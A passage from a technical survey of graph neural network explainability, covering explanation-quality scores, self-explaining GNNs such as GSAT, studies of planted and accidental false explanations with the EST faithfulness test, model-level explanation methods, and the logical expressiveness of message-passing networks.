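Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proposed a test that does not remove anything from the graph. If an explanation identifies the real cause of a label, a network taught to concentrate on it should cope better with unfamiliar data. Their explanation-generalisation score (EGS) for an explainer $E$ is

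$$\mathrm{EGS}(E)=\frac{P_{E}-P_{0}}{P_{0}}\times 100\%$$

where $P_0$ is an ordinary network's accuracy on data that differ from the training set, and $P_E$ is the accuracy of a network trained with the explainer's guidance. If guidance raises accuracy from 70% to 73.5%, the score is 5%.

Zhang and colleagues provide the guidance by finding the connected pattern that an explainer highlights most often and marking every place where it occurs. They then train a new network with a penalty on the gradient at all other nodes, which discourages it from responding to them. They split each dataset into four parts by some property, such as molecular weight, so that a network trained on light molecules is tested on heavier ones. The study covered two synthetic and two molecular datasets, eight explainers and four GNN designs, which required training 11,200 models.

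Guidance from the correct answers helped GAT in every case in the main results, by between 0.01% and 10.58%. On molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, most explainers also helped, though less than the correct answers did. One explainer, which multiplies gradients by inputs, made the network worse in two of the four splits. But on another set of molecules, the correct answers themselves reduced GIN's accuracy in two splits, perhaps because the experts' annotations left out some of the evidence.

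The score depends heavily on the step that turns explanations into a single pattern. On graphs with planted triangles, many explainers scored zero because their most common pattern was a path of three nodes. Such a path occurs almost everywhere, so every node counted as important and the guidance had no effect. For each split, Zhang and colleagues report the best result among the other three, which gives higher scores than an average would.

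More fundamentally, EGS doesn't measure faithfulness to the original model. Suppose a network predicts that molecules are mutagenic from a harmless group of atoms that is common among the mutagenic molecules in its training set. A faithful explanation would highlight that group, but it would get a low score because a new network trained to focus on the group would do badly on other molecules. Zhang and colleagues want explanations that identify causes, which suits a chemist looking for the structure behind a property, but someone auditing the model needs to know that it relied on the harmless group.

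## Networks built to explain themselves

A mask fitted after training feeds a finished network partial graphs that it never saw while learning. A self-explaining GNN avoids this by making the choice of subgraph part of the prediction:

$$f(G)=g(e(G))$$

The extractor $e$ is a GNN that takes the whole graph $G$ as input and gives each node or edge a score between 0 and 1. The high-scoring nodes or edges form the explanation subgraph. The classifier $g$ predicts the label from that subgraph. Training adjusts both parts together, so the classifier learns on the kind of partial graph it will later receive.

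These designs are meant to give explanations that are faithful by construction, since the classifier can't use information it isn't given. But this reasoning doesn't account for the extractor, which receives the whole graph. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) checked several such networks against different measures of faithfulness and found limitations in both the networks and the measures.

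### How GSAT selects a subgraph

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, introduced graph stochastic attention (GSAT), which limits the information that reaches the classifier by dropping edges at random. Training repeats these steps:

1. A GNN computes a state for every node.
2. For each edge, a small network takes the states of the two end nodes and outputs a probability $p$ of keeping the edge.
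3. GSAT keeps or drops each edge at random with that probability. (A smooth approximation of the draw lets gradients pass through it.)
4. The same GNN runs on what remains, and a final layer predicts the label.
5. An update to the weights lowers the prediction error plus a penalty on the probabilities.

The penalty is

$$\beta\sum_{\text{edges}}\Big[p\log\frac{p}{r}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}\Big]$$

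where $\beta$ sets its strength and $r$ is usually 0.7. Leaving $\beta$ aside, an edge costs nothing at $p=0.7$, 0.36 at $p=1$ and 1.20 at $p=0$. Edges that don't help the prediction therefore drift towards 0.7 and come and go at random. Suppose the label depends on a house with six edges. If each edge has a probability of 0.7, the whole house survives only 12% of the time, so it pays to raise all six probabilities towards 1. After training, the edges with probabilities near 1 are the explanation.

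GSAT, by Miao and colleagues, does not require the explanation to be connected or limit its size, which suits molecules with several relevant groups of atoms. However, its classifier also receives some edges outside the explanation.

On BA-2Motifs, the benchmark with planted houses and rings, the AUC for ranking edges in the planted shapes above other edges was 98.7% for GSAT, 84.6% for PGExplainer and 67.4% for GNNExplainer. GSAT barely changed accuracy on a set of molecules labelled by activity against HIV, where a GIN scored 76.7% without it and 76.5% with it. On artificial graphs with misleading correlations in the training data, GSAT raised a GIN's accuracy from 39.9% to 52.7%. With a stronger base network, GSAT improved accuracy very little on that dataset and reduced it on two versions with stronger correlations. Replacing the random draws with fixed fractional weights hurt the explanations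 more than any other change Miao and colleagues tried.

They also give a theorem, which they describe as guaranteeing interpretability. Suppose every graph contains a subgraph that determines the label and, apart from random noise, the label determines that subgraph. Then choosing that subgraph achieves the best possible value of the objective that GSAT approximates. The theorem does not rule out other choices that achieve the same value.

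SMGNN instead restricts the subgraph by penalizing its size, and DIR does so by keeping a fixed share of the graph. Prototype networks compare the input with learned typical examples, or prototypes, and predict from the similarities. They mostly explain a model in terms of general concepts, but some, such as ProtGNN, also pick out a small subgraph of each input and then behave much like SMGNN.

### What the training objective favours

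Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, show which explanations such penalties favour. They assume that the extractor gives only clear-cut scores and that the classifier labels every graph correctly, including a subgraph by itself. The loss is then lowest exactly when the extractor returns what they call a trivial explanation, a smallest subgraph that has the same label as the whole graph. In the four-node example, where C belongs to the class if its value exceeds 2.5, this is the edge C–D.

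Trivial explanations work well when the label depends on whether a graph contains some pattern, such as a nitro group in a molecule. Once the subgraph contains the pattern, restoring other parts of the graph can't remove it, so no such change can alter the prediction. A minimal subgraph with this guarantee is called a prime implicant.

Other rules lack this guarantee. For example, one classifier might accept any graph with at least one edge, and another any graph in which every node has an edge. Both accept a triangle, and for both the trivial explanation is a single edge with its two end nodes, so a user can't tell from the explanation which rule the model follows. Under the second rule, the explanation also doesn't ensure the label, because restoring the third node without its edges changes it. The prime implicant for that rule has two edges, which together reach all three nodes.

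Prime implicants are more informative in such cases, but they are hard to compute and can be very large. Even for patterns, a trivial explanation shows only one sufficient cause, so it can get the worst possible score for necessity if the graph contains others.

### A label encoded in the choice of node

The assumption about the classifier is strong, because a trained classifier only has to label the subgraphs its extractor passes to it. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (2026) drops the assumption and gives an example in which the explanation is unrelated to the prediction.

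Each graph in the example contains red and blue nodes joined at random, plus one green and one violet node with no edges. A graph is labelled positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones. The extractor can count the colours, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier receives only the selected node and outputs "positive" for violet and "negative" for green.

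Every prediction is correct, but the explanations would mislead a user into concluding that violet nodes make a graph positive. Every graph contains both a green and a violet node, so the presence of either is unrelated to the label. The extractor determines the label by counting nodes that the explanation leaves out, and the classifier then uses only the explanation. Swapping the two colours in both the extractor and the classifier would reverse the explanations without changing any prediction.

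The paper proves that training can favour this outcome. The proof covers GSAT, SMGNN and three other designs, with scores on nodes and a clear-cut extractor. If every graph contains the same set of marker nodes, one for each class, a network that uses them as a code achieves the lowest possible loss, because its accuracy is perfect and no explanation can be smaller than one node. With $r$ at 0.7, GSAT's penalty is 0.36 for the violet node, but would be 4.3 for a faithful explanation that listed 12 blue nodes.

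An extension of the theorem covers markers that are larger subgraphs and appear in only some of the graphs. As long as these markers are no larger than the correct explanation, using them gives no higher a loss. The code also satisfies the condition in Miao and colleagues' theorem, since the chosen node and the label determine each other, so their guarantee does not rule it out.

### Planting false explanations

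The researchers tested whether real networks can learn such codes by training GSAT, DIR and SMGNN to produce them. They chose a false explanation for each class, switched off the usual penalties, and added a loss that pushed the scores of the chosen nodes to 1 and all others to 0. The networks still had to predict the correct labels.

They used four datasets, each with its own false explanation: green or violet nodes for the coloured graphs, background patches for handwritten digits divided into superpixels, hydrogen or carbon atoms for molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, and punctuation for sentences labelled by sentiment. The network had to highlight the comma in a negative sentence and the full stop in a positive one, though every sentence contained both.

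In 11 of the 12 combinations, the F1 score against the planted explanation was at least 92%. F1 is high only if the network highlights most of the chosen nodes and few others. The exception was SMGNN on the sentences, which scored 59% on test sentences shorter than the training ones, but 96.5% on sentences like those in training. Accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points compared with normal training, and for DIR on the digits it rose from 42% to 95%.

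The attack requires control over training, which a company that sells both a model and its explanations would have. In a more worrying version, the explanation looks acceptable to people but conceals a feature the model uses. The researchers coloured two corner patches of each digit image to match its label, then trained GSAT and SMGNN to highlight only the digit. The explanations matched the digit almost perfectly, and accuracy was close to 100%. When the researchers gave the patches another class's colour, accuracy fell to 3.4% for GSAT and 0.1% for SMGNN, which shows that both networks relied heavily on the colour their explanations left out.

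### Measures that miss them, and one that catches more

The attacked networks produce explanations known to be false, which benchmarks with planted shapes lack. The same study used them to test faithfulness measures. Each measure could make up to 50 changes to a graph. A sufficiency measure rejected an explanation if any change outside it altered the prediction, and a necessity measure rejected it if a change to the explanation did not alter the prediction. The table shows the share of GSAT's false explanations that each measure rejected.

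| What the measure does | Coloured graphs | Digits | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the explanation (Fid−) | 12% | 65% | 21% | 51% |
| Deletes the explanation (Fid+) | 15% | 38% | 5% | 19% |
| Deletes random edges outside it | 11% | 99% | 70% | 14% |
| Swaps the rest for part of another graph | 3% | 99% | 99% | 7% |
| Changes the extractor's scores | 50% | 95% | 68% | 37% |
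| Extension sufficiency test (EST) | 49% | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The coloured graphs show why the standard tests fail. If a test keeps only the green node, the graph has no red or blue nodes, so blue doesn't outnumber red and the prediction stays negative. Deleting the green node leaves the classifier with nothing it recognises, so the node looks necessary and the explanation passes both tests. Deleting edges doesn't help because it never changes the number of red or blue nodes.

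The study proposes EST, the measure in the last row. It keeps the explanation $R$ and looks for the largest change in the output over all the graphs between $R$ and the full graph:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),f(G')\big)$$

where $d$ measures how far two outputs differ. In practice EST tries a limited number of these graphs, keeping about half of the remaining nodes and edges each time. Taking the maximum matters because one revealing change could disappear in an average. For a graph with three blue nodes and two red ones, dropping two blue nodes reverses the prediction and exposes the violet node as a false explanation.

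EST's 49% rejection rate on the coloured graphs is partly due to random sampling. If a graph has 80 red nodes and 20 blue ones, keeping a random half leaves roughly 40 red and 10 blue, and the prediction does not change. Keeping one blue node and no red ones would reverse the prediction, but random draws almost never produce that subset. With more draws, EST rejected about 65%.

A measure that rejected every explanation would also do well in this table, so the researchers trained other networks on the colours and digits to highlight all the relevant nodes. EST rejected at most 7% of these explanations on average in any combination. The measure that swaps in part of another graph rejected between 35% and 93%, which makes that measure's 99% on the digits less impressive than it looks.

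EST has weaknesses too. It can reject a faithful explanation because a reduced graph is unlike the training data, which the researchers accept to keep the test cautious. It also can't detect padding, since an explanation containing the entire graph always passes.

### False explanations without an attacker

The researchers then trained the three designs with their usual losses, choosing settings that favour small explanations. On the coloured graphs, they set DIR to keep 1% of the nodes instead of 50%. It was still 98% accurate, and in one run it selected the violet node for negative graphs. SMGNN was 98.9% accurate, and in one run it selected the green and violet nodes for negative graphs and no nodes for positive ones.

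The problem also appeared on real data. SMGNN classified 87% of digits correctly while highlighting background patches, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. When DIR could keep only 10% of a sentence, it often marked the comma and full stop in negative sentences and words such as "and" or "it" in positive ones. With this limit, its accuracy was 82.5%, about two percentage points lower than when it kept 60%.

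Other results were better. SMGNN picked out emotional words in the sentences, and EST rejected only 4% of those explanations. GSAT highlighted the digits along with some background, and EST rejected 2%. On the sentences, EST rejected none of GSAT's explanations, but only because GSAT marked every word.

These experiments show that false explanations can arise without an attacker, but not how common they are at ordinary settings, since the researchers pushed for small explanations. The theorem shows only that a solution with false explanations can be optimal, and training may settle on one without them. A user can't tell from the accuracy which has happened.

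Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that a weak penalty lets irrelevant edges into the subgraph, so networks trained from different random seeds give different explanations. Reducing the penalty to avoid a code can therefore make the explanation larger and less stable.

### Explaining an explanation

If a subgraph contains everything that mattered, running the network on it should produce the same subgraph again, but often it doesn't. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, trace this to message passing. The extractor scores an edge from the states of its two end nodes, which depend on those nodes' neighbours. Fading the neighbouring edges changes the states, and therefore the score, even though the network's weights stay the same.

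Important edges nevertheless tend to keep their scores. On BA-2Motifs, scores changed mainly for edges outside the planted shape. Tai and colleagues suggest that training gives some edges a lasting signal to keep or drop them, while the other edges' scores depend on their surroundings.

They tested this by checking whether an edge's score changed more when its neighbours' scores did. At moderate penalties, this link was stronger for unimportant edges than for important ones. As the penalty grew, important edges became more sensitive too, and accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81% at the strongest setting. This fits their account, in which a tight budget eventually removes the signal from edges the prediction needs. The evidence is a correlation in one design on one artificial dataset, so other explanations remain possible.

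Their remedy, self-denoising, runs the extractor twice and lowers the scores of unstable edges:

$$\tilde m=\max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\,|m_1-m_2|)\,m_1\big)$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are an edge's scores in the two runs, and $\eta$ sets the strength. With $\eta=1$, an edge that scores 0.8 and then 0.78 ends at 0.78, and one that scores 0.8 and then 0.4 ends at 0.48. In all 16 combinations of four designs and four datasets, the method improved agreement with the expected explanations, by up to 3.9 percentage points. It required 4–6% more computation, and its effect on sufficiency fidelity was mixed.

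*Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training networks to reproduce their own explanations, and argues that faithfulness and self-consistency are closely tied. But consistency alone can't rule out a code, because in the coloured graphs, running the network on just the green node returns the green node again.

### Attempts to prevent the problem

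One approach from language models adds a second model, trained to predict the label from everything outside the explanation. Training then pushes the extractor to include everything that would help this prediction. In the coloured graphs, the second model could still count the red and blue nodes, so a green or violet node would no longer be an optimal explanation. But according to *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, DIR already includes a similar safeguard and still learned to highlight punctuation. Adding the second model also encourages the extractor to include anything that merely correlates with the label.

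Another proposal is to share one GNN between the extractor and the classifier, as GSAT does, which may make codes less likely but doesn't rule out misleading explanations. In one run on the coloured graphs, GSAT marked roughly one red or one blue node per graph, although the task required comparing the number of red nodes with the number of blue ones. Training on explanations that people have marked as correct doesn't solve the problem either, as the digits with coloured corners show.

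To make several existing network designs less sensitive, Tai and colleagues recommend combining explanations from independently trained copies, which suppresses edges that only some copies select. Using five copies takes about five times as much computation as using one. The method defends less well against codes if all the copies learn to use the same marker.

Azzolin and colleagues instead change what the subgraph has to explain. Their dual-channel GNN combines a self-explaining GNN with a simple, readable model that ignores edges, and learns whether to use one or both. It performed as well as or better than ordinary self-explaining GNNs on three synthetic and five real datasets. The readable model could express a rule such as "more blue nodes than red" without a subgraph, because the rule involves no edges.

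## Describing the behaviour of a whole model

Model-level explanations describe what a network responds to in general, which a chemist can't learn from even a faithful explanation of its prediction for one molecule. The chemist could compare hundreds of such explanations to find what they share, but a model-level explanation describes this directly, with either a typical graph for each class or rules. For some kinds of network, logicians have also worked out exactly which rules are possible.

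### Building a graph edge by edge

Adjusting the pixels of an image until it excites a unit has no direct counterpart for graphs, because an edge is either present or absent. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, therefore trained a second network, a generator, to build a graph $G$ to which the trained model gives the highest possible probability $p_c(G)$ of a chosen class $c$. For molecules, it works as follows:

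1. Start with a single atom, usually carbon.
2. Choose an atom in the current graph, then choose a second atom, which may be in the graph already or be a new one from a list of allowed elements. Join the two.
3. Run the trained model on the new graph and compute a reward.
4. Adjust the generator so that well-rewarded choices become more likely. If the reward is negative, undo the last edge.
5. Repeat up to a set number of steps.

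The reward for a step is

$$R=\Big[p_c(G)-\frac1\ell\Big]+\lambda_1\,\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\Big[p_c(G_i)-\frac1\ell\Big]+\lambda_2 R_{\text{rules}}$$

where $\ell$ is the number of classes and $G_1,\dots,G_{10}$ are ten trial completions of the current graph. The completions matter because a bond may be useful only once later bonds have closed a ring. The last term penalises impossible graphs, such as those in which an atom has more bonds than its valence allows.

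Yuan and colleagues first explained a GCN that distinguished graphs with cycles from graphs without them. The graphs generated for the first class always contained cycles, and those for the second never did. They concluded that the model very likely detects cycles, but it could also classify both kinds correctly by looking only for nodes with a single neighbour. Every graph without cycles has at least one such node, while the grids, rings, wheels and ladders that made up the other class have none. Testing the model on rings with a tail attached would help show which strategy it uses.

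On MUTAG, a small set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, the graphs generated for the mutagenic class often contained carbon rings and NO₂ groups. Many graphs for the other class contained chlorine, but when Yuan and colleagues started the generator from other atoms, it also produced graphs with chlorine that the model classified as mutagenic. The first result is therefore not enough to conclude that the model treats chlorine as a sign that a molecule is harmless. A generated graph shows one combination that the model scores highly, and its parts may have a different effect in other combinations.

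### Learning a distribution over graphs

Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, avoided training a generator. They gave every possible edge a probability and adjusted all the probabilities together by gradient ascent, using temporary fractional edges much as PGExplainer does. Drawing from the final probabilities then gives a graph with whole edges. The quantity to maximise is

$$s_c(G)+\mu\,\cos\!\big(\psi(G),\,\bar\psi_c\big)$$

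Here $s_c$ is the model's score for the class before conversion to a probability, $\psi(G)$ is the model's internal representation of the graph, and $\bar\psi_c$ is the average representation of the training graphs in that class. The second term, the cosine, is largest when the two representations point in the same direction, and it replaces XGNN's hand-written rules. Explaining one class of MUTAG took 12 seconds on average, compared with 128 for XGNN. Wang and Shen could not reproduce XGNN's results on cycles.

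Wang and Shen's most informative result concerns a GCN that was 99.6% accurate at classifying graphs by which of four coloured motifs, if any, they contained. For two of the motifs, the generated graph matched the motif exactly. The graph generated for House-X, a house with both diagonals drawn in its square, did not match, although the model assigned it to that class with a probability of 1. Wang and Shen compared this graph with the real motif and guessed that the model relied on only a few local conditions: the orange and red nodes each have three neighbours, none of them purple, and the green and blue nodes each have four neighbours of other colours.

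To test the guess, they designed eight false motifs that also meet these conditions and attached each to the same 5,000 graphs. The model classified between 55% and 88% of these graphs as House-X, depending on the motif, compared with 99.8% for the real motif. So the model relies heavily on part of the intended pattern, which was not apparent from its test accuracy. The guessed conditions can't be a complete account, because the model rejected many graphs that meet them.

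A generated graph can also show that a model has learned no pattern that identifies a class. On MUTAG, the graph generated for the mutagenic class had five NO₂ groups. The graph for the non-mutagenic class had no special pattern, yet the model gave it a probability of 1 of belonging to that class. Wang and Shen inferred that the model detects signs of mutagenicity and predicts the non-mutagenic class when it finds none, and further experiments supported this. Faber and colleagues had warned that explanations of single predictions fail in such cases.

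The five NO₂ groups also show that maximising a score produces graphs that exaggerate the features of a class rather than resemble its typical members. In another experiment, on graphs with coloured cycles, the model became more confident as the number of cycles grew, so the generated graphs contained several cycles, although one would have been enough for the label.

The generated graph may also be one that never occurs. When Wang and Shen dropped the second term of their objective, the score for the mutagenic class rose much higher, but the NO₂ groups disappeared. The model does give such graphs a high score, so they are accurate evidence of how it behaves on strange inputs, but they are little evidence of how it classifies real molecules. The second term reduces this problem but can't eliminate it, because it compares representations instead of graphs. For example, a hexagon and a pair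 of triangles with identical node features have the same representation, so the term can't favour whichever occurs in the data.

### Combining patterns into formulas

One graph per class can't express a condition such as "a house or a wheel, but not both". *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) introduced GLGExplainer, which produces formulas with "and", "or" and "not". It first runs PGExplainer on every graph and drops the low-scoring edges, which leaves one or more connected pieces. A small GNN converts each piece into ten numbers, and training groups similar pieces around a few prototypes. A final network learns to predict the original model's output from the list of prototypes that occur in each graph. This network can be converted directly into a formula.

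The main test used random graphs with houses, grids and wheels attached. The correct label was 1 if a graph contained exactly two of the three shapes and 0 otherwise. GLGExplainer's formulas agreed with the model on 96% of test graphs, but they put graphs with all three shapes in class 1. The model had misclassified every training graph with all three shapes in the same way. This is good evidence that the formulas are faithful, because they described the model's behaviour and not just the correct labels.

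The results on real data are less convincing. For the larger Mutagenicity dataset, the method learned two prototypes, NO₂ and everything else, and its rule was that molecules with NO₂ are mutagenic. The rule agreed with the model on 81% of test molecules. But Azzolin and colleagues had set the cut-off for PGExplainer's edges to the value that best recovered the expected chemical groups, so the prominence of NO₂ partly reflects chemical knowledge they supplied. The formulas also depend on the quality of PGExplainer's explanations, as they acknowledge, and cannot include a pattern that PGExplainer misses.

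Learning prototypes during training does not guarantee better explanations. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested two self-explaining networks, ProtGNN and PGIB, by masking the prototypes each had learned for a class. They found that the prototypes did not faithfully explain the class as a whole.

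### Plain-language rules for large graphs

Motifs are useful for molecules because the same group of atoms occurs in many of them. *GnnXemplar* argues that explaining a model by motifs fails on large graphs, where exact subgraphs seldom repeat. In its version of Cora, each document has 1,433 features, so two documents are unlikely to match exactly, and two whole neighbourhoods are even less likely to. Searching for repeated subgraphs also takes too much computation, and a node's two-step neighbourhood may contain thousands of nodes, too many to read.

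The method therefore looks for repetition in the model's internal states. For each training node, it lists the nodes with the most similar final states among those with the same predicted class. A node that appears in many of these lists represents many others. The method builds a small set of such nodes, called exemplars, by repeatedly adding the one that represents the most nodes not yet represented.

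A language model then writes a rule for each exemplar as a short Python function. It receives summaries of some nodes that the exemplar represents and some that it doesn't, including their features and the predicted classes of the nodes around them. The function should return "true" only for the nodes that the exemplar represents. The method runs the function and sends the errors back to the language model for revision, until the function is accurate enough or the attempts run out. The language model then translates the final code into English. A node fits the description of a class if it satisfies the rule of any of that class's exemplars.

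The table compares the fidelity of the rules with that of GNNInterpreter, GLGExplainer and GCNeuron, which looks for concepts in single neurons. Fidelity here is the share of test nodes on which the rules agree with the GNN.

| Dataset | Nodes | GnnXemplar | Best of the three earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| WikiCS | 11,701 | 0.78 | No usable rule |
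| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 0.84 | No usable rule |
| Amazon-ratings | 24,492 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Questions | 48,921 | 0.92 | No usable rule |
| Minesweeper | 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| BA-Shapes | 300 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The earlier methods were at a disadvantage because they were designed for classifying small graphs. To use them here, the study cut out each node's neighbourhood and treated it as a separate graph. Some then ran out of memory, and others produced no formula or one that didn't apply to continuous features.

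GnnXemplar's figures need some caution too, because its rules can refer to the model's other predictions. One rule for Cora, for example, assigns a paper to the class "neural networks" if it contains terms such as "backpropagation" and most of the papers around it are in the same class. Such a rule can predict the GNN's output well, but it explains one prediction partly by others and does not explain how the model arrived at those.

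Even so, such a rule helped diagnose a fault. In the Questions dataset, inactive users are mostly connected to active ones, but the rule for inactive users described them as connected to each other. When the researchers inspected the predictions, they found that the rule matched the GNN's behaviour, because the GNN wrongly labelled the neighbours of inactive users as inactive too.

Sixty survey participants preferred the text to a drawing of the subgraph in 200 of 300 comparisons. This is evidence that the rules are easier to read, but not that they are faithful to the model.

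### Which formulas a network can express

All these rules are approximations, checked on a sample of graphs. Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, asked instead which rules a message-passing network can follow exactly, on every possible graph. They considered graphs in which each node has one of a finite set of colours. A rule is a formula that is true or false at each node, such as

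$$\text{Red}(x)\ \wedge\ \exists^{\ge 2}y\,\big(E(x,y)\wedge \text{Blue}(y)\big)$$

which means that $x$ is red and at least two nodes $y$ are blue and joined to $x$ by an edge.

The four-node graph, where A, B and C form a triangle and D is connected only to C, can illustrate the formula. Suppose A and D are blue, and B and C are red. A two-layer network can compute the formula exactly. The first layer counts a node's blue neighbours, subtracts 1 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, which gives 1 if the node has at least two blue neighbours and 0 otherwise. The second layer adds 1 to this result if the node itself is red, subtracts 1 and applies the same limits.

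| Node | Colour | Blue neighbours | After layer one | After layer two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Red | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | Blue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only C satisfies the formula. Each number in this network has an exact meaning. For example, the number after layer one is 1 if a node has at least two blue neighbours and 0 otherwise.

Barceló and colleagues proved that the same construction works for every formula of graded modal logic. This logic allows statements about a node's colour, "not", "and", and "at least $N$ neighbours satisfy" another such formula. They also proved that if a message-passing network exactly follows a formula of first-order logic, the standard language of "and", "not", "there is" and "for all", then that formula has an equivalent in graded modal logic. This holds whatever functions the network uses to pool and combine states.

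So no such network can implement the rule "this node is red and there is a green node somewhere in the graph". Take a network with $L$ layers and a chain of $L+2$ red nodes. Recolouring the last node green should change the answer for the first, but the information can't travel that far in $L$ layers. The network also can't implement the rule "this node is in a triangle", for the same reason that it can't distinguish a hexagon from two triangles.

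A global readout pools the states of all nodes at every layer and passes the result to each node. This removes the limit on how far information can travel. In one experiment, networks had to identify the nodes in a line that fit the rule "red, and there is a blue node somewhere". A network with one layer and a readout was 100% accurate, while an ordinary network with seven layers reached 89%. The 89% is modest, because always answering "no" would score about 80%. On a real protein dataset, the readout brought no improvement.

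Barceló and colleagues showed that networks with readouts can follow every formula of a larger language, C2, which allows two variables and counting. They left open whether C2 covers every first-order formula such networks can follow. Hauke and Wałęga proved that it does not in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (2025). According to *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (Funk and Kojelis, 2026), these formulas can be described exactly in simpler terms if no node has more than a fixed number of neighbours, or if the pooling of neighbours is limited. The general case is still open.

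### Rules proved to hold for a trained network

The theorems concern what a design can compute, not what a particular trained network does. Separate work extracts rules from trained networks and proves that they hold. It mostly deals with GNNs that predict facts missing from knowledge graphs, which store facts such as "Paris is the capital of France" as edges of different types.

Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, call a rule sound for a GNN if, on any dataset, the GNN predicts everything that follows from the rule. This is a much stricter requirement than fidelity on a test set. For example, the rule "if $x$ is the capital of $y$, then $x$ is located in $y$" is sound only if no other facts in the dataset can stop the GNN from predicting the location.

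It is impossible to check a rule on every dataset, but for some networks this isn't necessary. If all the weights that affect an output are zero or positive, and the network pools with a sum, adding facts to a dataset can never lower that output. So if the network makes the rule's prediction on the smallest datasets that meet the rule's condition, it will make it on every dataset that meets the condition.

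Networks trained in the ordinary way also have negative weights. Morris and colleagues trained such networks on several benchmarks and verified that no standard rule, without negation, was sound for them, even when the networks were almost perfectly accurate on data that the researchers had generated with simple rules. For every output, adding enough new facts could push the score below the threshold. Setting small weights to zero during training increased the number of sound rules but reduced accuracy.

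The networks may still have followed the rules on the data. Suppose a capital gets a score of 3, each unrelated neighbour subtracts 0.1, and the network predicts the location if the score is at least 1. The rule then fails for a capital with 21 unrelated neighbours. If no city in the data has that many, the rule correctly describes every prediction the network makes on that data, but it is still unsound.

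Restricting a network to non-negative weights can do little harm to its performance. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) reports that networks that pool with a mean performed as well on standard benchmarks with this restriction as without it, or better. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) reports good performance and many sound rules for networks that use scoring functions, a more common way of predicting missing facts.

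The rules that a network provably follows, called sound rules, may be very simple. Suppose a mean-pooling network always gives a positive label to nodes with a blue neighbour. Adding $m$ neighbours without any features reduces the blue neighbour's share of the mean to $1/(m+1)$, which approaches zero. If the label stays positive for every $m$, the blue neighbour's colour can't be necessary, and any neighbour will do. Morris and Horrocks proved that all sound rules in a broad class reduce in this way to conditions on the node's own features and on which types of edge it has. Some of the sound rules they extracted were nonsensical, although the networks did well on test data. Finding such rules is useful because the proof shows that the network follows them and that the explainer is not at fault.

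### Whether logic makes graph networks easier to analyse

These results are evidence against the claim that graphs make networks harder to analyse. Permutation symmetry prevents a GNN's weights from being displayed as a spatial pattern, but it also makes a layer depend only on a node's state and the collection of its neighbours' states, which logic can describe exactly. Input features such as "nitrogen" and "red" can also appear in a formula that people understand, while a formula about a photo would have to start from conditions such as "this pixel is brighter than 0.4".

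But the objection holds only under restrictions. The exact descriptions assume a finite set of node labels, so they don't directly cover continuous features. Many networks also compute something that first-order logic can't express. Morris and Horrocks give the example of a mean-pooling network that checks whether at least half of a node's neighbours have some property. Richer languages can express some of these comparisons. *A Logic for Reasoning About Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* (2024) adds weighted sums of counts and shows how to turn every formula of its language into a GNN. Another option is to limit the network. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025) proves that every network whose pooling ignores repeats beyond a fixed number has an equivalent formula.

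An equivalent formula may still be far too long to read. Suppose nodes are red or blue, and a network can count neighbours of each kind only as 0, 1, 2 or at least 3. After one layer it can distinguish 32 kinds of node, based on the node's own colour and its counts of red and blue neighbours. After two layers it can distinguish about 560 trillion, and in the worst case the formula has to specify an answer for each. A network that has learned a simple rule may have a short formula, but the theorem does not provide a way to find it.

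Someone who can choose the design before training may well accept non-negative weights to get provable rules. A trained network with negative weights may have no sound rules. Methods such as GLGExplainer and GnnXemplar can still produce approximate rules for it, but the rules' fidelity has to be measured again whenever the network is used on a different kind of graph.

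## Features inside the network

The small network for "this node is red and has at least two blue neighbours" was easy to read because someone had chosen its weights to compute that rule. Training does not guarantee that a network will be this easy to read, so researchers have to find out afterwards what the entries of its node states represent.

### Single neurons

In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) looked for the meaning of single neurons, a neuron being one entry of the state taken across all nodes. They started with simple statements about a node, such as "is nitrogen" or "is next to a carbon", and combined them with "and", "or" and "not". If $C$ is the set of nodes that fit a concept, $h_i$ is the neuron's value at node $i$, and $S$ is the set of nodes where that value exceeds a threshold,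 the match between neuron and concept is

$$\text{score}=\frac{|S\cap C|}{|S\cup C|}\times\frac{\sum_{i\in S\cap C}h_i}{\sum_i h_i}$$

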